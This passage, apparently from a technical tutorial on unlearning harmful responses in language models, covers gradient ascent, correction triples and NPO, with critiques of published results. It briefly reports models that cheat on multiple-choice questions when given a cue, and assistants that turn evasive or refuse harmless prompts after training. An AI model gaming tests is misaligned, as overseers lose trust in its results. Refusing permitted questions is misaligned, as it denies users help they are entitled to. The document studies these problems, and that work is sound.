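NVIDIA trained a reward model on these pairs and on general data on human preferences. The reward model then scored Nemotron's responses during reinforcement learning, so the training did not use a forgetting loss. The pairs for harmful prompts still have the form of corrected triples. The pairs for safe prompts do too, except that the response to remove is a refusal, and they could complement the losses that guard against over-refusal.

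A developer who adapts the recipe for unlearning has to decide which prompt to store with each harmful response. A model might produce insults only when someone disguises the request. If the developer pairs those insults with the plain request, the forget set will contain a response that the model would hardly ever have given to that request. Storing the disguised prompt avoids this and also trains the model to resist that disguise. If the model gives harmful answers to both versions, it makes sense to include both.

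### What a good correction looks like

A correction can be a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, or a partial answer that leaves out the harmful part. These invented corrections all respond to the earlier request for insults about someone's smelly hair:

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with reasons | "I won't write insults about his hair, because they would humiliate him without solving the problem." |
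| Safe partial answer | "I won't write insults, but you could tell him in private: 'I'd want a friend to tell me, so I'm telling you.'" |

Bare refusals are safe and easy to produce, but the user learns nothing from them. Crowdworkers had rewarded an earlier assistant from Bai and colleagues for evasive answers to harmful prompts, and it learned to avoid controversial questions. After one objectionable question, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. For the new study, Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers comparing the models to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. They report that the assistant they trained with AI feedback was almost never evasive.

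Ji and colleagues gave their annotators similar instructions. Their guidelines compare two refusals to explain how to hurt people with sulfuric acid, and rate a bare apology as less helpful than one that also warns that the acid is highly corrosive and describes first aid. In a case about bribing an official to end a lawsuit, the safe response says that bribery is illegal, adds that there may be legal ways to settle, and suggests consulting a lawyer. This partial answer is better than either kind of refusal, because the person has a real problem with a lawful solution.

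However, giving reasons can turn into lecturing. When Bai and colleagues trained their model too much, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. They rewrote some principles to discourage this. *C3AI* (2025) lists a principle from Anthropic that favours harmless responses that aren't "preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", and another that favours asking for clarification when a question is unclear.

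A developer can change the tone of corrected refusals without making them less safe. Maiya and colleagues trained one model to adopt different characters, then asked the original and the trained versions where to buy steroids. All of them refused, but in different tones. The original model just said it couldn't help, the caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, and the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger before mentioning legal supplements.

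A short refusal with a specific reason is a good default. A partial answer is better when the user probably has a legitimate need, but it takes more care to write because some of the harmful content may remain. The reason for refusing a request to build a weapon should be brief and contain no technical detail. Questions about self-harm need a different kind of answer, and NVIDIA's instructions for these encourage the model to mention suicide prevention helplines.

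### On-policy and borrowed examples

An on-policy example is a response sampled from the model being trained, while a borrowed one comes from a person, another model or a public dataset. Either response in a triple can be on-policy or borrowed.

A harmful response sampled from the model itself (an on-policy response) shows a fault that the model has. A response from another source may be so unlikely under the model that there is little to unlearn, and making an unlikely response even less likely can be counterproductive. On-policy sampling also provides examples of faults specific to one model, such as its deceptive answers. But these examples go out of date during training, because a response the model often gave at the start may be rare halfway through.

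Responses from other sources are useful when sampling from the model finds too few harmful answers, as on a dangerous subject where only one answer in ten thousand is harmful. Many developers can also share one carefully labelled dataset. A correction from another source may be better written than anything a small model could produce.

But better corrections don't always give a safer model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More is Less* on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF using direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one, and varied only the source of the two responses. They then tried to provoke harmful answers with 100 test prompts. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six models, where lower is safer.

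| Preferred response | Rejected response | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own safest response | The model's own least safe response | 14% |
| The best from a pool of 11 models | The worst from the same pool | 22% |
| The dataset's preferred response | The dataset's rejected response | 26% |
| The best from a pool of 6 small models | The worst from the same pool | 28% |
| A response by GPT-4o | The model's own response | 54% |
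| A response by a larger open model | The model's own response | 55% |
| The dataset's preferred response | The model's own response | 57% |

In the first row and both pool rows, a reward model chose the best and worst responses.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. The table also supports a narrower conclusion, that the preferred and rejected responses in a pair should come from the same source. The dataset's own pairs contained no responses from the model, yet attacks succeeded less than half as often after training on them as after training on pairs that combined the dataset's preferred responses with the model's own rejected ones.

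The researchers think that mixed pairs let the model take a shortcut, possibly by learning to write in GPT-4o's style without learning what made its answers safe. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of response apart almost perfectly. But the researchers couldn't identify which feature of the responses was responsible. Training on one set of mixed pairs gave an attack success of 51%. Matching the lengths of the responses lowered this only to 49%, while cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60% and matching the responses for relevance raised it to 53%.

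Maiya and colleagues also combined a stronger model's responses with the small model's own, and their method worked. They wanted to change the small model's manner, so copying the stronger model's style was part of the goal. In safety training, copying the style can make a model seem to have learned the intended behavior when it hasn't.

The advantage of on-policy examples may be smaller for other models and losses. All six models had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so they could usually produce a safe response for the reward model to choose. If a model gives only harmful answers, its developer will have to get corrections from another source or ask the model to revise its answers. Revision suits this problem well because the same model writes both responses, so their styles are likely to be similar. In NVIDIA's method, the two responses often come from different models, but all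 five models contribute to both the preferred and the rejected responses, so the source alone doesn't show which response is preferred.

For borrowed harmful responses, the developer can calculate how likely each one is under the reference model. Long responses have lower log-probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so the fair measure is the average per token. For a response $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, it is

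$$\frac{1}{n} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If the model's own answers to a prompt have an average log-probability of about −1 per token, and an answer from another source averages −5, the model would hardly ever write that answer itself.

### A checklist for accepting a triple

1. The prompt makes sense without any missing text. Ji and colleagues' annotators discard prompts that lack necessary context or consist of a single word.
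2. The old response breaks a written harm policy, and the reviewer can name the category and severity of the harm.
3. The correction is safe by the same policy. Being less harmful than the old response isn't enough.
4. The correction responds to this particular prompt, and its facts, dates and links are right.
5. Neither response contains leftover instructions, critique, garbled text or repeated emojis.
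6. Both responses come from the same model or the same pool of models. If they don't, the developer should test whether a simple classifier can separate the two kinds almost perfectly across the dataset.
7. The reference model gives the harmful response a log-probability per token close to that of its own answers to the prompt.
8. The triple belongs to a batch that has passed a random check. Ji and colleagues' human inspectors required at least 85% of their sample to pass, and a stricter threshold is sensible for severe harms.

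## Gradient ascent: pushing the harmful responses down

Gradient ascent raises the prediction loss on harmful responses. It needs only negative pairs, so a developer can begin before anyone has written a correction. But most of the words in a harmful response are harmless, and gradient ascent makes those less likely too.

### Negative training for dialogue models

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used ascent on small chatbots four years before Yao and colleagues used it on larger models. They started from the quantity they wanted to reduce, the average rate of bad responses. Let $c(x, y)$ be 1 if $y$ is a bad response to the prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. The rate and its gradient are

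$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[c(x, y)\big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[c(x, y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over the model's own responses. To lower the rate, then, one samples responses from the model, picks out the bad ones and makes them less likely, which is gradient ascent on their prediction loss. Strictly, the formula covers only responses that the model gives at that point in training, and not a list that someone collected beforehand.

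In their main experiment, He and Glass used a fixed list of 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid". They trained chatbots on three kinds of conversation: technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, telephone calls (Switchboard) and film subtitles (OpenSubtitles). For each malicious sentence, a program searched for a prompt that made the chatbot likely to reply with it. A sentence counted as a hit if the chatbot assigned its words at least as high a probability as the average word of an ordinary reply. After each hit, the researchers alternated gradient ascent steps on the malicious sentence with ordinary training steps on normal conversation until the sentence no longer counted as a hit. They went through the list 20 times, with a new search each time.

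They then tested the chatbots on 500 similar sentences that were not in the training list. The last column shows the results after another model added 2,000 paraphrases to the list. Perplexity measures how badly the chatbot predicts ordinary replies, so a rise means the chatbot has been damaged.

| Conversations | Measure | Before | After training on 500 sentences | After training on 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
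| Ubuntu | Hits on unseen sentences | 12.6% | 2% | 0% |
| | Perplexity | 59.5 | 60.4 | 62.1 |
| Switchboard | Hits on unseen sentences | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| | Perplexity | 42.8 | 42.9 | 43.5 |
| OpenSubtitles | Hits on unseen sentences | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6% |
| | Perplexity | 70.8 | 77.9 | 74.1 |

The effect spread to new sentences, and more examples made it spread further. But common words in the malicious sentences sometimes became unlikely even in normal conversation, so He and Glass exempted seven tokens from the ascent steps: "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the marker that ends a reply. Even then, almost every word of a malicious sentence lost probability. The researchers would have preferred a chatbot that avoided only the key words, such as "take my revenge" in "i shall take my revenge".

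The loss has one term per word. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in a bad sentence, because the label doesn't identify which part of the sentence is bad.

A second experiment, on dull replies such as "i don't know", had a similar problem. Every negative example contained the end marker, so the chatbots became less likely to stop and wrote long, ungrammatical replies. He and Glass fixed this by cutting the penalty on the marker to a tenth of its original size.

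### The three-term objective

Yao and colleagues chose ascent because a negative pair shows which direction is wrong but not which is right. They also argued that it costs about as much as ordinary fine-tuning, and that a large language model has enough capacity to tolerate a method that would be too disruptive for a small classifier. To limit the damage, they added two further losses. Each training step is

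$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \epsilon_1 \nabla_\theta L_{\text{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla_\theta L_{\text{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla_\theta L_{\text{nor}}$$

where the three $\epsilon$ values are weights. The first two use the prediction loss on a response, written $L(x, y; \theta)$. The forgetting term adds it up over the forget set $F$ and flips its sign:

$$L_{\text{fgt}} = -\sum_{(x, y) \in F} L(x, y; \theta)$$

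Because the sign is flipped, a step that reduces $L_{\text{fgt}}$ raises the prediction loss on the harmful responses. This loss has no upper bound, so gradient ascent can diverge.

Yao and colleagues found that ascent worked much better on the response alone than on the prompt and response together. A short calculation suggests why. The log-probability of the whole text splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

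Gradient ascent on the whole text, prompt and response together, could increase the loss just by making the prompt less likely. The model would then be worse at predicting the question "What are some insults for someone with smelly hair?" but just as likely to answer it with an insult. Training would also penalise phrases like "what are some", which also appear in ordinary questions.

The random-mismatch term trains the model to answer each harmful prompt with text that has nothing to do with it. For a set $Y$ of unrelated responses, it is

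$$L_{\text{rdn}} = \sum_{(x, \cdot) \in F} \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{r \in Y} L(x, r; \theta)$$

The loss on the unrelated responses has its normal sign, so training makes them more likely. For example, the hair question might get an answer about vaccines. The published code, ByteDance's *LLM Unlearning* (2023), draws five random answers for each batch from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The pool includes the answers that TruthfulQA lists as incorrect.

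Yao and colleagues include this term because a model can stop giving a harmful answer either by forgetting the harmful part or by losing the ability to write coherent text. The unrelated answers are grammatical, so training on them should discourage the loss of coherence.

The other reason concerns responses on which ascent has little grip. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the harmful response and $g_r$ the gradient for the unrelated one. If both have equal weight and the step size is $\eta$, one step changes the harmful response's loss by about

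$$\eta \lVert g \rVert^2 - \eta \, g^\top g_r$$

The first part comes from ascent and is close to zero when $g$ is small. The second part comes from the mismatch term and helps if the two gradients point in opposite directions. They likely do to some extent, since making one answer more probable leaves less probability for others. If $g$ has length 0.1 and $g_r$ has length 1 and points exactly the other way, ascent contributes $0.01\eta$ and the mismatch term $0.1\eta$. But the second part also contains $g$, so it shrinks too, only more slowly. The mismatch term can therefore speed up weak ascent but can't entirely replace it.

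The last term protects ordinary answers:

$$L_{\text{nor}} = \sum_{(x, y) \in N} \sum_{i} \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

$N$ is the retain set, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This loss pulls the model's predictions towards the reference model's at every token of an ordinary answer.

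### Weights, batches and learning rates

Yao and colleagues tested the method on two of Meta's OPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Every unlearning run lasted 1,000 batches.

| Model | Method | Pairs per batch | $\epsilon_1$ (forget) | $\epsilon_2$ (mismatch) | $\epsilon_3$ (retain) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Ascent | 2 | 0.5 | none | 1 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
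| | Ascent with mismatch | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| OPT-2.7B | Ascent | 1 | 0.1 | none | 1 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| | Ascent with mismatch | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Llama 2 7B | Ascent | 2 | 0.05 | none | 1 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| | Ascent with mismatch | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |

In these experiments, "ascent" includes the retain term and leaves out only the mismatch term. For Llama 2, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

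Each run used only 1,000 or 2,000 negative pairs, which is well within reach of a small team. But it is hard to tell what the mismatch term does, because the runs with and without it also differed in other settings. On OPT-1.3B, the run with mismatch had a learning rate ten times lower than the run without it. On the other two models, its forgetting weight was 20 and 40 times higher.

Researchers still use gradient ascent with a retain term as a comparison method. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) applies it to models that cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a cue. The forget set has 500 pairs, the learning rate is $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and the retain loss has a weight of 5.

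### Results on three models

The forget set came from PKU-SafeRLHF and the retain set from TruthfulQA. The researchers tested each model on 200 prompts from the forget set, 200 harmful prompts it had not trained on, and 200 ordinary TruthfulQA questions. As a baseline, they trained each original model on BookCorpus without any forgetting loss.

A moderation model from the PKU-SafeRLHF team judged which answers were harmful. Diversity is the share of different tokens in the output. Fluency measures how predictable the text is to the original model, and lower numbers mean more predictable text. Yao and colleagues call this measure perplexity, but some of their figures are below 1, which is impossible for perplexity, so the figures are probably average losses. They marked fluency as not meaningful when more than 80% of the text was one repeated character.

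The utility column shows a reward model's scores for the quality of answers to the ordinary questions. Similarity measures how close those answers are to the original model's. Higher is better for both. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the forget set and the second is for unseen harmful prompts.

| Model | Training | Harmful rate | Diversity | Fluency | Utility | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
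| OPT-1.3B | None | 47% / 53% | 0.79 / 0.80 | 2.66 / 2.72 | −3.60 | −0.78 |
| | Books | 34.5% / 34.5% | 0.58 / 0.58 | 2.69 / 2.75 | −5.26 | −1.14 |
| | Ascent | 1% / 3% | 0.12 / 0.10 | Not meaningful | −3.84 | −1.03 |
| | Ascent with mismatch | 6% / 7% | 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.51 / 1.56 | −2.98 | −0.94 |
| OPT-2.7B | None | 52.5% / 52.5% | 0.82 / 0.81 | 2.72 / 2.74 | −3.61 | −0.83 |
| | Books | 15% / 16% | 0.57 / 0.57 | 3.80 / 3.79 | −5.41 | −1.47 |
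| | Ascent | 1.5% / 4% | 0.21 / 0.27 | Not meaningful | −3.28 | −1.00 |
| | Ascent with mismatch | 3% / 4% | 0.28 / 0.22 | Not meaningful | −2.96 | −1.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 54% / 51.5% | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.80 / 0.80 | −3.34 | −0.42 |
| | Books | 51% / 52.5% | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.80 / 0.82 | −2.94 | −0.44 |
| | Ascent | 2% / 1% | 0.95 / 0.96 | 1.29 / 1.30 | −4.25 | −0.69 |
| | Ascent with mismatch | 1% / 3% | 0.24 / 0.17 | Not meaningful | −3.44 | −1.32 |

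Both versions of gradient ascent cut the share of harmful responses from about half to between 1% and 7%, and they worked nearly as well on unseen prompts as on the forget set. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models forgot the concept of harmful behaviour, not just the individual examples.

The published samples suggest a less favorable explanation, since most replies to harmful prompts are blank or meaningless. Even the diversity scores that look good are misleading. Llama 2 scored highest after plain ascent, but its typical reply to a harmful prompt was a fragment of typesetting code repeated without spaces. OPT-1.3B with mismatch scored 0.83, yet five of its seven sample replies to forget-set prompts are blank. One of the other two is the single word "I", and the other answers a question about stealing money with a remark about the size of the solar system. The 0.83 score makes sense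 only if the calculation skipped blank replies.

The baseline also shows that a model can become less harmful just by no longer answering the question. Training OPT-2.7B on books, with no attempt to remove harmful responses, cut its harmful rate to 15%, and its answers turned into fragments of dialogue from fiction.

Some of the "harmful" test prompts were harmless. One asked how to reduce the risk of being struck by lightning, and the original Llama 2 advised against standing under a tall tree. After plain ascent, the model replied with the code fragment, and after ascent with mismatch it gave a blank response. Both count as successes under the harmful rate. Yao and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 conference version of the paper that the method might cause refusals on normal prompts.

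Ordinary answers were better preserved, though not fully. After plain ascent, Llama 2 still named Elvis Presley's songs, but when asked for the best beer in the world it wrote lines of Python. Yao and colleagues credit the mismatch term with better utility, and utility scores with the term are higher than with plain ascent on all three models. On both OPT models they are even higher than the original model's, which the researchers attribute to chance in the sampling. On the two larger models, though, answers were less similar to the original model's with the mismatch term than with plain ascent. Since the stated aim was to keep ordinary answers as they were, these results don't clearly favour the mismatch term.

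Yao and colleagues also used the method on copyrighted text and false answers. They trained the models on a Harry Potter novel, then tried to extract passages from it. Unlearning reduced the share of attempts that leaked text from between 15% and 81% to at most 1%, and the models then mostly repeated a single character. On deliberately misleading questions, it reduced the share of false answers from between 45.5% and 60% to between 8.5% and 15%. The researchers explain that the model only has to tell misleading questions from ordinary ones and stop answering the misleading ones, without learning any correct answers. The same explanation fits the harmful prompts, where the models seem to have learned to recognise a type of question and give no useful reply.

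### Why a loss of 60 did not stop harmful answers

In an earlier trial on OPT-1.3B, Yao and colleagues used gradient ascent alone. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful responses had passed 60, but the model still gave insults and other harmful answers. These stopped only after about 1,000 batches, by which point the sample replies were blank.

ByteDance's code averages the loss over the tokens of the answer. If the reported loss of 60 uses the same average, the typical recorded token had a probability of about $e^{-60}$, or one in $10^{26}$, so the model had practically no chance of repeating a recorded answer. If 60 were instead a sum over a long response, it would be unremarkable, since 20 tokens with a loss of 3 each would reach it.

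It could still give a different harmful answer. Suppose half of a model's answers to the hair question are insulting, and the recorded insult makes up one answer in a thousand. If training removes that insult completely and the other answers share its probability in proportion, the insulting share falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.001}{1 - 0.001} \approx 49.95\%$$

The loss on the recorded insult can rise without limit. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains that the loss rises when the score of the recorded token falls or when the scores of other tokens rise, and those other tokens can begin another insult.

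He and Glass's formula suggests the same problem, because it requires bad responses that the model currently gives. By batch 200, much of the ascent was probably pushing down answers that the model would no longer have given, while the data lacked the insults it had switched to.

Further training eventually worked because all responses depend on the same parameters. Changes that make thousands of tokens less likely also affect similar answers and, in the end, the model's ability to write at all. In this trial, with no retain term, the model's answers to ordinary prompts also got worse. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated an empty answer heading.

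Yao and colleagues recommend continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss jumps. The loss is a poor signal for when to stop, so a developer would do better to sample answers to held-out prompts at regular intervals and stop when the answers are acceptable. ByteDance's code is supposed to stop when the loss reaches 100, but it checks the loss after flipping its sign, so the value is never above zero and the rule never takes effect.

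### The claim to beat RLHF

Yao and colleagues write that unlearning achieves better alignment than RLHF with 2% of the computing time. They tested this on OPT-1.3B with PKU-SafeRLHF data, comparing unlearning with the full RLHF procedure and with its first stage alone, supervised fine-tuning on good responses. Their chart of running times on a single Nvidia A100 GPU goes up to eight hours, so unlearning took at most about ten minutes.

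| Training of OPT-1.3B | Harmful rate, forget set | Harmful rate, unseen prompts | Diversity, unseen prompts | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34% | 38% | 0.81 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |
| Ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| Ascent with mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| Ascent with a template | 1% | 3% | 0.82 | −3.26 |

The claim about time is convincing, though it leaves out the time spent finding good settings. The researchers chose different unlearning weights for each model but left RLHF mostly at its default settings.

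The claim about alignment is much weaker. Plain ascent had a lower harmful rate than RLHF, but mostly because it produced blanks. With mismatch, 12 of 200 answers on the forget set were harmful, compared with 8 for RLHF. On unseen prompts, the counts were 14 and 15. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

The harmful rate also favours a model that doesn't answer, because a blank reply always passes, while the judge can find faults in the text a model writes after RLHF. None of the metrics measures how good the replies to harmful prompts are. The utility scores favour unlearning too, because its retain set came from TruthfulQA, the source of the ordinary test questions, while RLHF included no training on questions from that source.

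The judge was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, which Yao and colleagues regard as a reason to trust its ratings. Both methods also used that dataset, so the choice of judge doesn't obviously favour either, but the results cover only harm as the dataset's annotators defined it. A judge trained on other data might have detected kinds of harm that this one missed.

Yao and colleagues have not always claimed that their method performs better than RLHF. ByteDance's notes to the 2023 code describe its performance as "comparable to RLHF", as do Yao and colleagues' slides for the 2024 conference, although the conference paper still says "better". "Comparable" is the fairer word, and it applies only to the harmful rate of one small model.

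### Silence and templates

Yao and colleagues report the blank replies openly. They argue that nonsense is "the best we can do" with negative examples alone, because such examples don't show what a helpful answer looks like.

The argument holds under its own assumptions, but their template experiment suggests that those assumptions are stricter than necessary. They replaced the random answers in the mismatch term with a single sentence, "I can't assist it.", and adjusted the weights. The harmful rate was the same as with plain ascent, and the model replied to harmful prompts with a readable refusal. Writing one sentence takes little effort compared with collecting 1,000 negative pairs. However, the experiment covered only OPT-1.3B, and a stock refusal is still a poor answer to someone who asks about lightning.

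The researchers also suggest leaving the training unchanged and having a program replace any nonsensical output with a refusal. *Exclusive Unlearning* uses a similar program in its 2026 tests of ascent, which returns a fixed refusal if the model's predictions are close to uniform, meaning that every token is about equally likely. The tests applied ascent to four newer models, from the Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families, using 40,000 harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The models also trained on medical data to preserve their medical skills. With medical training alone, attacks that used plain harmful questions succeeded in 6% to 19% of cases, and adding ascent reduced this to zero on every model. When the questions were disguised to get past refusals, attacks still succeeded in 21% to 42% of cases on the models with ascent, compared with 3% to 29% on models trained with DPO.

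Adding a retain term doesn't prevent nonsense on harmful topics. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports a run on Mistral-7B with 9,000 harmful examples and a divergence penalty on 5,800 ordinary ones. The model stayed coherent on harmless prompts but repeated empty answer headings on unsafe topics, much as OPT-1.3B had done three years earlier.

### Choosing which examples to push down

Yao and colleagues gave every negative pair the same weight, but unlearning some pairs helps more than unlearning others, and unlearning some does harm. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* tested this by unlearning 150 random groups of 32 negative examples from Llama 2, one group at a time, on each of three datasets. Unlearning some groups improved the model's alignment, while unlearning others made it worse.

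The paper estimates the effect of one example from two gradients. Let $J$ be the average score that a reward model gives to the language model's answers, and $\omega$ the weight on the example. Unlearning a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes $J$ by roughly

$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2} \, \nabla_\theta J^\top \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Making a harmful response less likely raises the average score when the two gradients point in opposite directions. It lowers the score when they point the same way, which could happen if the harmful response shares most of its wording with good ones. The paper's method, Unlearning to Align, gives larger weights to the examples that help most and can set the other weights to zero.

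This selection requires a reward model to calculate $J$, but one of the main reasons to use negative examples alone was to avoid collecting the human judgements needed to train one. A less demanding option is to unlearn a few small batches separately and compare the resulting answers on held-out prompts, both harmful and ordinary.

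## Losses that stop pushing once a response is forgotten

Gradient ascent keeps pushing down the probability of a harmful response long after the model has stopped giving it. Newer losses weaken this push as the response becomes unlikely, so a long training run does less damage. The best known is negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024.

### Why gradient ascent diverges

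Gradient ascent on the prediction loss minimizes the log-probability of the harmful response. The log-probability has no minimum, because a probability can get arbitrarily close to zero, so training has no natural endpoint. Zhang and colleagues use a simple classifier to show that the steps also don't shrink as training continues. If the steps did shrink, the lack of a minimum would matter less.

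The classifier sorts an input $x$ into one of $K$ classes. Each class $k$ has its own parameters $\theta_k$, which give it a score $\theta_k^\top x$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\theta_k^\top x}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\theta_j^\top x}}$$

To unlearn the label $l$, gradient ascent minimizes $\log p_l$. The gradient for that label's parameters is

$$\nabla_{\theta_l} \log p_l = (1 - p_l)\, x$$

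When the label has a probability of 0.5, the push is half of $x$. As the probability approaches zero, the push grows to all of $x$ and stays there. If $x$ has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each further step lowers the label's score by about 0.1. A thousand steps lower it by about 100, even though the classifier had already stopped choosing that label.

The logarithm causes the problem. The gradient of the probability itself, $p_l(1 - p_l)\,x$, shrinks as $p_l$ approaches zero, but taking the logarithm divides the gradient by $p_l$, so it no longer shrinks. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) calls this mechanism "inverse confidence" and identifies it as the main cause of excessive unlearning.

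A language model also uses a softmax to choose each token, so the same calculation applies to every token of a harmful response. The model uses the same parameters for all its other predictions, which get worse as the parameters move further from their starting values. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse.

### Unlikelihood training

A loss whose push fades already existed in 2019. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of its short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For an unwanted token with probability $p$, their unlikelihood loss is

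$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1 - p)$$

This loss is never negative, and it reaches zero when the token's probability is zero. It pushes on the token's score with strength $p$, while gradient ascent pushes with strength $1 - p$.

| Probability of the token | Push from gradient ascent | Push from unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

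Gradient ascent is weakest on a token that the model is almost certain to produce, where unlikelihood training is strongest.

Welleck and colleagues used the loss in two ways. During ordinary training, they used it to penalize tokens that had already appeared in the text. They also had the model write its own continuations and penalized any token that belonged to a repeated phrase. This second method uses on-policy examples, as He and Glass's formula requires, and it substantially reduced repetition in under 1,500 updates.

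*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) found that the first version can make irrelevant tokens more likely, and that when it penalizes several tokens at one position, some may go unpenalized. The second fault wouldn't affect a forget set, because each position in a harmful response has only one recorded token.

### Deriving NPO from DPO

NPO applies the fade to a whole response and measures it against the reference model. Zhang and colleagues derived it from DPO. For each response, DPO uses the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the reference model. With $r_+$ for the preferred response's ratio, $r_-$ for the rejected one's and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, the DPO loss for one prompt is

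$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sigma(\beta \log r_+ - \beta \log r_-)$$

The constant $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. A negative pair has no preferred response, so Zhang and colleagues drop the first term inside the brackets. They also double the constant in front, which makes the push start at the same strength as gradient ascent. The harmful response takes the place of the rejected one, and its ratio is $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Then

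$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\beta \log r) = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)$$

Since $r^\beta$ is positive, the loss is always above zero, and it approaches zero as the probability of the response does, whereas the gradient ascent loss has no lower bound.

For very small $\beta$, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Writing $r^\beta$ as $e^{\beta \log r}$ and expanding the logarithm gives

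$$L_{\text{NPO}} \approx \frac{2}{\beta} \log 2 + \log r = \frac{2}{\beta} \log 2 + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Only the middle term depends on the parameters, and it is the quantity that gradient ascent minimizes.

For larger $\beta$, the difference shows in the gradient. Differentiating the loss with respect to $\log r$ gives a weight $W$, and the chain rule does the rest:

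$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = W \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad W = \frac{2 r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

NPO is therefore gradient ascent with a weight on each response. The weight starts at 1, when $r = 1$, and shrinks towards zero as the response becomes less likely.

Zhang and colleagues proved how much this slows the divergence in the simple case of a two-class classifier with no more forget examples than parameters and little overlap between the examples. The distance the parameters travel grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 would multiply the distance by 100 under gradient ascent and roughly double it under NPO.

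### Choosing beta

The weight depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the fall in the response's log-probability. The usual value of $\beta$ in DPO is 0.1.

| Fall in log-probability | Weight, $\beta = 0.01$ | Weight, $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight, $\beta = 1$ | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.00009 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.24 | Almost 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | Almost 0 | 1 |

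With $\beta = 0.1$, a fall of 10 in the log-probability means $r^\beta = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so the weight is $0.74 / 1.37 \approx 0.54$. In general, the weight reaches one half when the log-probability has fallen by about $1.1/\beta$. A small $\beta$ gives more forgetting and a greater risk of collapse, while a large $\beta$ stops training early.

The right value also depends on the length of the responses, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If it falls by 50 over 10 tokens, the fall is 5 per token, which divides each token's probability by about 150 on average. Over 500 tokens, the same fall is 0.1 per token, so the average token keeps 90% of its probability. NPO gives both responses the same weight, 0.013. The model is very unlikely to repeat the 500-token response word for word, but its predictions have hardly changed, so it could easily give a similar answer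 in other words.

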